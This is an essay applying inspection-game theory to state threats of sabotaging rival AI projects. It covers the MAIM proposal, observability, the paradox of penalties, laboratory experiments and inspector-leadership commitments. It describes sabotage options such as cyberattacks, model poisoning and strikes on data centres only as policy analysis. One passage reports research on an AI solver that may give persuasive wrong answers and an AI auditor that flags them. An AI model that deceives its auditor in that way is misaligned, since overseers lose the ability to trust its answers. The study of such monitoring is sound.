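# Inspection games and the observability that a threat to sabotage AI projects requires

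## The threat to sabotage AI projects and why it depends on seeing them

Suppose that state A warns state B that it will disable B's leading AI project if B lets AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. B replies that it has no such plan. Any such work would happen in buildings that A's officials may not enter, on computers that from outside look much like those running B's search engines and chatbots. A must therefore judge from indirect evidence whether B has crossed the line, and B must guess how good that evidence will be before deciding whether to cross it. If B expects A to notice and act, the threat may deter B. If B expects to finish the work unnoticed, the threat will not deter it, however many weapons A has. If B expects A to strike on a mistaken suspicion even when B complies, B gains little by complying.

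Writers on AI and international security have discussed threats of this kind mostly since 2025, but the relevant mathematics comes from older work on inspection games. In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps a rule that it might benefit from breaking. Game theorists have studied these games since the early 1960s, first for arms control and then for nuclear safeguards.

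### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for a sabotage threat is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The paper's concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a state that alone had such AI could invent new weapons so fast that it might undermine nuclear deterrence, and that no rival could rely on a promise of peaceful use.

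MAIM is partly a plan and partly a prediction that powerful states will threaten to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can carry out the threat because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as a ladder of escalating steps, with espionage at the bottom and physical strikes near the top. The steps in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic scenarios, include cyberattacks, "model poisoning" (secret tampering that spoils a model) and, at the extreme, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

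The plan consists of measures to make this situation less volatile. As Hendrycks and Khoja list them, states should

- set out a ladder of escalation, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war;
- tie sabotage explicitly to concrete national security interests;
- hold talks among several states to clarify and revise the red lines;
- refrain from hardening AI projects against attack in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation;
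- adopt shared transparency and verification measures.

Jason Ross Arnold, who criticises the proposal in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), says it also includes building data centres in rural areas, where a strike would not kill civilians. The simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

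The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state pre-emptively disrupts a rival's project when it perceives an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim would not know who carried it out. They also set a more modest standard of success for MAIM, which is supposed to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime that they can verify better.

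The change of trigger makes the threat depend heavily on intelligence. Nobody overlooks a nuclear attack, and a state whose missile submarines would survive one can wait until it is sure. An AI project about to become dangerous may look much like one that is not in satellite images or intercepted emails, and a state that waits for certainty may wait too long. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they attribute the problem to the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but a deterrent still has to work under the visibility that exists.

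The idea has since spread to other policy writers. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. It recommends that American officials rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how they would step in to keep China from building such AI. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the lead author, Jacob Stokes, also discussed infiltration, cyberattack and, as a last and most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial treated the idea as a think tank's and not yet a government's, but expressed fear that it might become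 official policy. It also complained that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could come to count as a "strategic threat". This complaint points to a real difficulty for the side making the threat, because a state that cannot tell which of its activities would provoke an attack has no reason to give up any particular one.

### Deterrence, thresholds and ways of watching

Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behaviour. A narrower definition suits the mathematics better. A deters B from an act if B prefers not to commit it, given the consequences B expects. The sabotage threshold is the AI activity or level of development that a state says or implies it will respond to with sabotage. A violation is activity beyond that threshold.

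The MAIM literature concentrates on the threshold of an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. They single it out because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and because it could end with no state in control of the result. They think the line need not be exact, because some ambiguity also deters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are both unclear and impossible to monitor.

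State A has three ways of learning whether B has crossed the line. Espionage means recruiting insiders, breaking into networks and stealing documents. National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which it uses without the other side's consent. Inspection by consent means that B opens its sites or records to A, or to a body that both trust, under agreed rules.

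Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with methods that need nobody's permission and to add consensual ones later, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted data-centre inspections. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes a consensual system in detail. It imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every AI training run above a set quantity of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat compares these with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when it finds a discrepancy. The agreement is meant to give both sides warning and does not involve sabotage. Daley also cites a caution from the arms-control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the access that reassures one side can show it where the other is vulnerable. This risk matters more under a threat of sabotage,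 because the state that reads the inspection report might also choose the targets.

### Games, payoffs and a ticket inspector

In game theory, a game is a situation where several parties each choose an action and the result for each depends on everyone's choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for one party. Ticket inspection on a train is a game between a rider and an inspector. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60, a rider who buys a ticket has a payoff of −3 whatever the inspector does. A rider who doesn't buy one has a payoff of −60 if an inspector is on board and 0 if not.

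A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff against a given action by the other player. A rider's best response is to buy a ticket if an inspector is certain to board, and not to buy one if the inspector is certain to stay away. The railway company does best to send an inspector when riders aren't buying tickets, because it would otherwise lose fares, and to save the inspector's wage when they are. So no pair of predictable choices lasts. If inspectors always board, everybody buys a ticket and the company is tempted to save the wages. Once it does, riders stop buying tickets and the inspectors come back.

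The solution is a randomised strategy, in which a player chooses between actions at random, with probabilities the player sets. If an inspector boards with probability p, a rider without a ticket expects to lose 60p euros, which equals the €3 fare when p is one in twenty. If inspectors board at random more often than that, buying a ticket is the rider's best response, even though almost nineteen trains in twenty might carry no inspector. A pair of randomised strategies is called a mixed-strategy equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

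Most of the structure of the ticket inspection game still applies if A is the inspector, B is the rider, and a forbidden AI project is the free ride. The fine is harder to translate, because a railway profits from collecting it, whereas sabotage may do great harm to the state that carries it out, and may even risk war.

### Where inspection games come from

The original subject of inspection games was a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which, as Daley recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each government based its figure on how much remaining doubt it would accept, and neither figure came from a seismologist. The negotiations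 for a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the powers signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required visits.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) had already modelled this sort of problem as a game. The inspector may examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on arms production or seismic events under a test ban. The other side may tamper with the evidence to make detection less likely. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) restates the basic version as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can check in only k of n periods. The smuggler may act once, knows k, and learns of each inspection as it happens.

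If a smuggler must act on one of n occasions and the inspector can check k of them, the inspector catches the act with probability k/n when both sides play as well as they can. In a hypothetical year with 100 suspicious tremors, one of them a secret test, three visits would catch the test 3 percent of the time and seven visits 7 percent, assuming a visit to the right site always detects it. Moving from Khrushchev's three visits to Washington's seven would therefore more than double the chance of discovery.

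Michael Maschler extended Dresher's game a few years later. He let the two sides' interests differ without being exactly opposed, and let the inspector announce its randomised plan in advance, which he thought reasonable for arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the later history into phases. Work on the test ban, from about 1961 to 1968, was mostly pure game theory and paid little attention to measurement errors. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then shifted the subject to nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material against their own measurements, so the models had to include statistics. From 1985 the field turned to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and to what many saw as failures of safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. By 2002, when Avenhaus,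 von Stengel and Zamir published the standard survey, *Inspection games*, accountants and environmental regulators had found uses for the same models.

### Units of compute

Computing hardware may play the role in monitoring AI that seismic events played in monitoring the test ban. Developers train advanced AI systems on specialised chips and count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The hardware is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> of these operations a second in the arithmetic common in AI training. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip, a unit that lets an inspector add up chips of different makes and generations. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at peak speed for thirty days would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,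 though real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

Ten thousand is also the size of facility that outsiders can detect, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements. The figure rests on a single piece of open research, which is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale but not how much smaller a detectable site could be. The taxonomy does not address what response should follow detection or what would make that response a deterrent.

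### The observability condition

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable sabotage regime requires each side to have "sufficient visibility and sabotage capability". Inspection theory can specify what counts as "sufficient". The observability condition is that a rival must detect and respond to a crossing of the threshold often enough, early enough and with few enough errors that the other side does better by complying than by violating.

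No published model appears to solve an inspection game for sabotage threats against AI projects. The closest model is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), where the economist Li Gan analyses two countries that agree to pause frontier AI, pay for monitoring, and may each cheat in secret. A country that catches the other restarts its own development, and Gan works out when that prospect is enough to deter both from cheating. Sabotage changes both the penalty and what the punisher loses by imposing it, so the treaty results carry over only with adjustments.

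How often A must catch a violation depends on the size of the temptation and the penalty. Checking one train in twenty was enough when the temptation was €3 and the fine was €60. The temptation of superintelligence may be enormous, and the penalty may be modest because, as critics at RAND quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja point out, a state that halts its programme out of fear loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. The closer those two losses are, the more often A must catch violations.

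Inspectors can miss violations or raise false alarms, and both errors weaken deterrence. An inspector who overlooks half the fare-dodgers must ride twice as often to have the same effect, and one who also fines people holding valid tickets gives passengers less reason to buy them. In Arnold's AI example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service.

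Timing also matters, because sabotage that arrives after B has its superintelligence may be useless, whereas a railway can post a fine the following week and lose nothing by the delay. The critical time is the longest delay after which detecting a violation still allows an effective response. Its length is disputed. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks a recursion could run its course in days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. Gan's pause has a similar window, which shrinks as the stock of chips grows, even if neither side's AI improves.

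All of this requires a visible sign. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, so the negotiators of 1963 at least had tremors to argue about. Data centres and their power supplies are also visible, as Daley notes, but whether a data centre is running an intelligence recursion depends on what its chips are doing and how far people still direct that work. The same building could house a recursion one month and a chatbot the next.

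## The basic inspection game: why some cheating remains when checking is costly

Suppose that B owns a data centre that could run either a forbidden AI project or an ordinary chatbot. Each month A decides whether to inspect it closely, which takes analysts' time and may expose an informant. In the same month, B decides whether to run the forbidden project, without knowing whether A will inspect. This is the basic inspection game, in which one inspector and one inspectee each have two choices.

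### Why no pair of fixed choices lasts

B gets 0 if it complies, gains G if it violates the rule undetected, and loses L if A catches and punishes it. A check detects a violation with probability d, and without a check A detects nothing. Each check reduces A's payoff by c. A loses H if it misses a violation. If it catches one, it still loses a share a of H, because a response rarely undoes all the damage. In this version A always punishes a violation it detects, and there are no false alarms.

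This example uses G = 10, L = 40, d = 0.8, c = 1, H = 100 and a = 0.2. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a state would gain from a forbidden AI project. Multiplying all of B's payoffs by ten, or all of A's, would not change how often either side acts, so only their proportions matter. The table gives B's expected payoff first and A's second.

| | A checks | A does not check |
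|---|---|---|
| B complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| B violates | −30, −37 | 10, −100 |

When A checks a violator, the violator loses 40 with an 80% chance and gains 10 with a 20% chance, which averages to −30. A's −37 is the sum of three average losses: 1 for the check, 16 from violations it catches (an 80% chance of losing 20), and 20 from violations it misses (a 20% chance of losing 100).

As on the train, whichever fixed choices A and B make, one of them would do better by switching. If B complies, A saves 1 by not checking, but if A does not check, B gains 10 by violating. If B violates, A loses 37 by checking and 100 by not checking, so A does better to check. If A checks, B avoids a loss of 30 by complying.

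### The inspection rate and the violation rate

Both sides must therefore randomise. Let p be the inspection rate, the probability that A checks in a given month, and let q be the violation rate, the probability that B violates. In equilibrium each side must be indifferent between its two choices, because a side that strictly preferred one would choose it every time, and the other side would exploit that.

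B's indifference determines p. A both checks and finds a violation with probability pd, so a violation brings B

(1 − pd)G − pdL = G − pd(G + L).

Complying brings 0. The two are equal when

G = pd(G + L), which gives p = G / (d(G + L)).

With the numbers above, p = 10 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.25.

A's indifference determines q. If A does not check, it expects to lose qH. If it checks, it expects to lose

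c + q(daH + (1 − d)H).

A check therefore reduces the expected harm by qd(1 − a)H, and A is indifferent when this reduction equals the price of the check:

c = qd(1 − a)H, which gives q = c / (d(1 − a)H).

Here q = 1 / (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.

So A inspects the data centre one month in four, and B runs the forbidden project about one month in 64. The violation rate cannot fall to zero, because A would then have no reason to check. Avenhaus and colleagues (1996) describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. The basic game comes close to that ideal when checks are cheap, but some violations always remain.

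Both formulas hold only when they give rates below 1. For p, this means B must expect a net loss from violating when A is certain to check, and for q, A must expect a net gain from checking when B is certain to violate. The running example easily meets both conditions.

### What a heavier penalty changes

Apart from d, which appears in both formulas, p depends only on B's payoffs and q only on A's. So B's temptation to cheat determines how often A checks, and A's costs determine how often B cheats, which is the reverse of what most people expect.

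Suppose A doubles the penalty to L = 80. If A still checked one month in four, B's expected payoff from a violation would be 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −8, and B would stop. A would then be paying for checks that found nothing, and would cut back. Once A checked in fewer than about 14 percent of months, B would again gain from violating and would resume. In the new equilibrium, A inspects in about 14 percent of months and B still violates in 1.6 percent.

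The heavier penalty leaves A's expected loss unchanged at 1.56 a month. A saves about 0.11 a month on checks, but it now catches 11 percent of violations instead of 20 percent, which adds about 0.11 a month in harm. Changing one number at a time in the running example gives the following rates.

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1.6% | 20% |
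| Penalty L rises from 40 to 80 | 14% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Gain G rises from 10 to 100 | 89% | 1.6% | 71% |
| Cost of a check c falls from 1 to 0.5 | 25% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Detection probability d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 50% | 3.1% | 20% |
| Share a of the harm that remains after detection rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 25% | 3.1% | 20% |

If A is a state threatening sabotage, a more destructive threat lets A check less often, but B crosses the line as often as before. For example, A could raise L by threatening to destroy B's data centres instead of only corrupting some files. Cheaper monitoring makes B cross the line less often. Better monitoring does too, and it also lets A check less often.

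The table also shows the effect of higher stakes. If superintelligence makes G ten times larger, B does not violate more often in this model, but A has to check almost every month to keep B's violation rate from rising. If A's fear of a rival's superintelligence makes H ten times larger, the violation rate drops to about 0.16 percent, because a smaller chance of a violation is enough to justify a check.

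The formula for q also shows how the violation rate depends on whether A gains or loses by punishing B. If A collected 40 from every violator it caught, as a railway collects a fine, it would gain more from checking and the violation rate would fall to about 1.0 percent. If sabotage instead reduced A's payoff by 40, through retaliation or a damaged economy, A would gain less from checking and the rate would rise to 3.1 percent, as in the last row of the table. Threatening a missile strike that hurts B twice as much as a cyberattack, but also risks a war, could therefore lead to more violations than threatening the cyberattack. This result comes from the formula for q and the invented payoffs, and no one appears to have worked it out for sabotage in the literature on inspection games.

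### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call the effect of L on the two rates the "paradox of penalties" and trace it to the political scientist George Tsebelis. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) starts with a person who has no umbrella and is deciding whether to go out. That person needs to know the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what they decide. A driver deciding whether to speed faces a different problem, because the police choose where to be, and they would rather patrol where people speed and relax where nobody does. Tsebelis calls it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to treat such an opponent like the weather, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

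Tsebelis's main target was the economic theory of crime, which Gary Becker founded in 1968. If the chance of getting caught is fixed, a higher fine reduces offending. Tsebelis accepts that this may happen in the short run, but he expects the police to notice the drop and patrol less until offending returns to its old level. In his model, welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive also reduce policing and leave crime unchanged. He concludes that anyone who wants fewer offences should change the payoffs of the police.

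Tsebelis also applied the model to economic sanctions, which governments imposed more and more often even though scholars mostly believed they did not work. He argues that if a sanction would outweigh the target's gain from misbehaving, the mixed equilibrium applies, so the sanction's severity doesn't affect how often the target misbehaves. If the gain is larger, the target always misbehaves. Severity still helps determine which case applies. In the running example, B would violate even under constant checks if its gain exceeded 160, and doubling L to 80 would raise that limit to 320. No increase in severity would deter a state that expects superintelligence to be worth more than anything a rival could destroy.

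Tsebelis knew that few people reason like game theorists, and he argued that the result does not depend on their doing so. He argued that the same rates arise if each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, if both sides drift towards whatever has worked better, or if a calculating police force faces a public that only adapts. He also extended the argument to offenders with many crimes to choose from. A heavier penalty for one crime then either leaves the offender's behaviour unchanged or shifts it to a different mix of crimes.

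The case with several crimes matters for AI because a state may have several places to break the rule. Suppose B has two data centres and may misuse one of them in any month, while A can check only one a month. With the payoffs from the running example, B violates at each site 1.6 percent of the time, or 3.1 percent in all, because a check is worth making only if the chance of a violation at that site is at least 1.6 percent.

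Tsebelis's claim that the mixed equilibrium also describes games in which the players move in turn holds only if the second player cannot see what the first has done, and this limit matters for sabotage. With sanctions, for example, the target first decides whether to misbehave, and another country then decides whether to punish it. If that country can see what the target did, Tsebelis's own assumptions about its preferences imply that it will punish only violations, and a target that expects this will comply. Some cheating remains in the basic game only because the inspector must spend resources to find out whether it has occurred.

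Tsebelis offered thin evidence, which he himself called indirect. He pointed to Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the research insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. But a real effect that was hard to measure could have led to the same finding. Laboratory experiments can test his claim more directly, because the experimenter can change the penalty and hold everything else constant.

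### Experiments that varied the penalty

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran the inspection game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions, then played 30 rounds as either an inspectee or an inspector. Each round placed them in a new group of two inspectees and two inspectors. An inspectee could steal from the other inspectee, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector was responsible for one inspectee and could pay 5 points to check on them, earning 10 if that inspectee had stolen.

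Inspectees caught stealing paid a fine of 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 points in the other half. One version of the experiment began with the low fine and the other with the high fine. In equilibrium, inspectors check 83 percent of the time under the low fine and 20 percent under the high one, while inspectees steal half of the time under either fine. The table compares these predictions with the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

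| | Equilibrium | Low fine first | High fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Checks, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Checks, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

When the fine was high, inspectors checked less, as Tsebelis would expect, though the drop was smaller than he would expect. Inspectees also stole less, which he would not expect. Neither side was close to its best response. If inspectors check 40 percent of the time and the fine is 25, a theft loses the inspectee 5 points on average, yet inspectees facing roughly that rate of checking stole about two times in five.

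Rauhut and Junker then simulated players whose choices mixed calculation with chance. Players without randomness reproduced the equilibrium on average, although their rates of theft and checking swung widely around it. As the share of chance grew, the fine began to deter theft. The simulation that best matched the human data was one in which chance made up about half of every decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfectly rational, which would reverse the usual view of deterrence. The simulations are weaker evidence than the experiment because Rauhut and Junker chose the kind of randomness, and they acknowledge that this choice drives the results.

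The swings in the simulation are a problem for Tsebelis's claim that players who merely adapt will arrive at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues meet the same problem when they train an AI solver, which answers questions and may give a persuasive wrong answer, together with an AI auditor, which decides whether to flag the answer. Their game's equilibrium has the same form as the one for A and B, but they point out that players who learn step by step may circle around it without settling. They address this by continually adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52 percent. Two rival states have no higher authority to adjust their payoffs in this way, so A and B might alternate between years of close watching and years of neglect, with violations concentrated in the years of neglect.

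Results from other experiments are more consistent about how inspectors respond to higher penalties than about how offenders do. Rauhut (2009) designed an experiment to test the game-theoretic prediction in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, and later described the result as confirming that higher punishments reduce inspections but not crime. Agarwal and colleagues, who also cite later experiments, agree that inspectors check less, but they conclude that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

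*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) varied the inspectors' rewards instead of the fine, with 200 participants. In equilibrium, higher rewards should reduce offending without increasing inspections. Offending did fall, but inspections also rose. Both here and when fines rose, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponent's, which departs from the theory in a way that helps deterrence. The case for better monitoring is still stronger than the case for heavier penalties, because theory and experiment agree that better monitoring reduces violations. Only the experiments show this for heavier penalties, which also led inspectors to check less.

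Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for breaking a standard with bonuses for keeping it. They write that standard theory predicts fines will deter non-compliance and bonuses will encourage it, and their experiment confirmed that fines deter. The prediction appears to contradict Tsebelis, but it would follow from the formula for q if the inspecting authority keeps the fines and pays the bonuses, because a fine then makes checking more valuable and a bonus makes it more expensive. The two accounts differ over who receives the money, and a state that carries out sabotage receives none.

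All of these players were individuals playing for small sums, and most played many rounds with prompt feedback. Governments have analysts to do the calculations, but they get little practice at this game and may never learn what their rival did. It is hard to say whether governments would come closer to the equilibrium than the participants in Leipzig.

### The assumptions behind the result

Some of the model's assumptions do little harm if they are slightly wrong. Others carry the result.

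In the basic two-player game, the penalty L affects how often A checks but not how often B violates. This no longer holds with a third player. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, analyses three-player games, including one in which an inspector faces two parties who may collude. Rival AI projects may well have several watchers. Suppose that A and another state both fear B's project, that each has the payoffs from the running example, and that a detection by either protects both. Each then checks only about 13 percent of the time, partly relying on the other, and B violates 1.75 percent of the time, slightly more often than when A watches alone. Doubling L lowers the violation rate to 1.66 percent.

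The model also assumes that punishment follows whenever a check reveals a violation. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), a discussion paper that combines theory with a laboratory experiment, considers cases where guilt is uncertain. Higher fines may then weaken deterrence by making people less willing to punish. This concern is greater when the punishment is bombing a data centre based on ambiguous intelligence.

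A and B must also know each other's payoffs, and a mistake about them can greatly change how often B violates. Suppose A believes B's gain is 10 and checks 25 percent of the time, but the gain is really 20. B then expects a violation to bring it 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 8, so it violates every time. If A instead overestimates the gain, it makes some unnecessary checks and B always complies. Given how little anyone knows about the value of superintelligence, A has reason to check more often than its best estimate of B's gain would require.

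The game also lasts for a single round. If A and B played it afresh every month, B would violate on average once in 64 months, and the chance of at least one violation within ten years would be about 85 percent. A railway can tolerate that, but a state that fears a single successful violation may not. But repetition also lets the parties reward and punish past behaviour. Rauhut and Junker mention an objection by William Bianco and colleagues, who argued in 1990 that the simple model leaves out deals an inspectee might make with an inspector, such as a conditional promise to comply. In an experiment on repeated play between employers and employees, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) found that sanctions and rewards after an inspection were equally effective in reducing shirking.

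Finally, A and B choose at the same time, so neither can commit in advance. A would like to check slightly more than 25 percent of the time, because B would then always comply. But once B complies, A is better off not checking, and B knows this. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an auditor that commits to its audit rates before anyone files a report, and proves that heavier penalties can then only help the auditor. An inspector who could commit this way would escape the paradox of penalties and eliminate the remaining violations.

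## Announcing an inspection rate and being bound by it

Suppose that A announces at the start of the year that it will inspect B's data centre with a probability of 26 percent each month, and that A cannot go back on this. B then knows the odds but not whether A will inspect in any particular month. A violation would bring B 10 − 0.26 × 0.8 × 50 = −0.4 on average, and compliance brings 0, so B complies every month.

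Inspector leadership is a version of the inspection game in which the inspector first announces its inspection rate and then cannot depart from it. Economists call any game with this structure a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modified an older model of competing firms so that one firm chose its output before the other. In the general definition in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), the leader commits to a strategy, which may be randomised, and the follower learns that strategy in full before choosing a best response.

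### What the commitment is worth

If A commits to an inspection rate p below 25 percent, B violates every month, and A's expected loss is 100 − 63p, or about 85 at 24 percent. If A commits to a rate above 25 percent, B complies and A's only loss is from the checks themselves, 0.26 a month at 26 percent. Without commitment, A loses 1.56 a month and B violates 1.6 percent of the time. B's expected payoff is 0 in both games, so commitment helps A without making B worse off.

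At exactly 25 percent, B is indifferent between complying and violating, so it isn't obvious why it should comply. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector, and noted that the inspector could otherwise announce a slightly higher rate. Von Stengel uses the second point to show that B complies in any equilibrium. If B sometimes violated at 25 percent, A would do better to announce 25.1 percent, better still to announce 25.01 percent, and so on, with no best choice. An equilibrium requires A to have a best choice, so B must comply at 25 percent, where A's loss is 0.25.

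In practice A should commit to a rate well above the minimum that deters B. A loses 0.01 a month for each extra percentage point of inspection, but about 84 if the rate falls just short. A rate of 50 percent would deter B even if B's gain were 26 instead of 10, and A would lose 0.5. Even if A committed to inspecting every month, it would lose only 1, which is less than it loses in the basic game.

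The table shows A's expected monthly loss with and without a commitment when one number in the running example changes.

| Change | A's loss without commitment | A's loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 0.25 |
| Penalty L rises from 40 to 80 | 1.56 | 0.14 |
| Gain G rises from 10 to 100 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| Detection probability d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| Punishing B costs A 40 | 3.13 | 0.25 |

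A heavier penalty now helps A, because A can check less often and B still complies. The last row matters most for sabotage, because with a commitment, punishing B no longer adds to A's loss. Von Stengel notes that the same result holds in his model however much the inspector loses from a caught violation, because the inspector never catches one. But B must also believe that A would carry out the sabotage, and committing to inspect does not commit A to that.

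The advantage of leading extends beyond these numbers. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove for a broad class of two-player games that a leader does at least as well in equilibrium as it would if both sides chose at the same time.

### Who can lead, and for how long

Maschler argues for letting the inspector lead because it is free to announce how often it will check, while the inspectee has already promised to do its duty and so cannot openly threaten to break its word. The 2002 survey by Avenhaus and colleagues also treats leadership as a natural fit for inspection games.

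This reasoning fits a treaty better than a bare threat of sabotage. If B has signed nothing, it can say openly that it intends to build superintelligence whatever A does. With the running example's payoffs, A would respond to this vow by checking every month, and B would lose 30 on average. The vow could benefit B if B also persuaded A that sabotage was not worthwhile.

In Dresher's setting of limited visits, Maschler found that the inspector should commit to essentially the same random plan as before, and the inspectee then complies with certainty as long as visits remain. Von Stengel extends this to an inspectee who may violate several times for different rewards, as in a series of thefts of nuclear material where the theft that completes a bomb may be worth the most. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, and the inspector doesn't learn of violations in periods without a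 visit. The inspectee again complies until the visits run out, then violates in every remaining period until it has done all it intended.

A case with two months and one visit shows both parts of this result. Suppose B plans one violation, a visit always detects it, and A has already paid for the visit. The other payoffs are the same as in the running example. A commits to a one-in-six chance of using the visit in the first month, and otherwise saves it for the second.

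- If B violates in the first month, it gains 10 five times in six and loses 40 one time in six, which averages to about 1.7.
- If B waits, then one time in six it sees A use up the visit and can safely gain 10 in the second month. Otherwise it complies throughout. This also averages to about 1.7.

B is therefore willing to wait, and A's expected loss is one-sixth of 100, or about 17. Without the commitment, B violates in the first month more than half the time and A's expected loss is about 56. Commitment helps A a great deal, but it does not stop B from violating once A has used up its visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection instead of a number of visits, and use a public device to draw lots, so that B could never be sure it was safe from inspection.

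### Why the draw must be verifiable

All of this depends on A keeping its word, even though A would still rather skip its checks once B complies. If A could quietly ignore its announcement, B would disregard it, and both sides would be back in the basic game. Von Stengel accepts that his result requires an inspector who can commit.

His answer is a "roulette wheel", or some other randomising device that calls for an inspection with a probability the other side can verify. Suppose a drum holds 100 slips, 25 of which say "inspect", and officials from both countries watch the slips go in. Each month A's inspector draws one, reads it privately and locks it in a box. At the end of the month both sides open the box and return the slip to the drum. B can verify the odds because it saw the slips go in, and it can verify that A obeyed the draw because it knows whether inspectors came. B must not see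 the slip earlier, or it would violate in the months without an inspection.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992) report in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems follow what they call the inspector-leadership principle. The inspector tells the inspectee beforehand which measurements will raise an alarm, and then keeps to that rule. They apply the principle to inspections that can produce false alarms, and find that under certain assumptions the inspectee still complies. The best rule sets the false-alarm rate at the point where violating and complying are worth the same to the inspectee. A would therefore have to tell B both how often it will look and what it will take as proof of guilt.

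### Whether a reputation could replace the wheel

A state that cannot offer a verifiable random draw might still earn trust by keeping to its announced inspection rate for years. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies one inspector who cares about the future and faces a population of short-sighted, imperfectly rational potential criminals. He finds that this inspector does exactly as well as one who could commit to an inspection rate.

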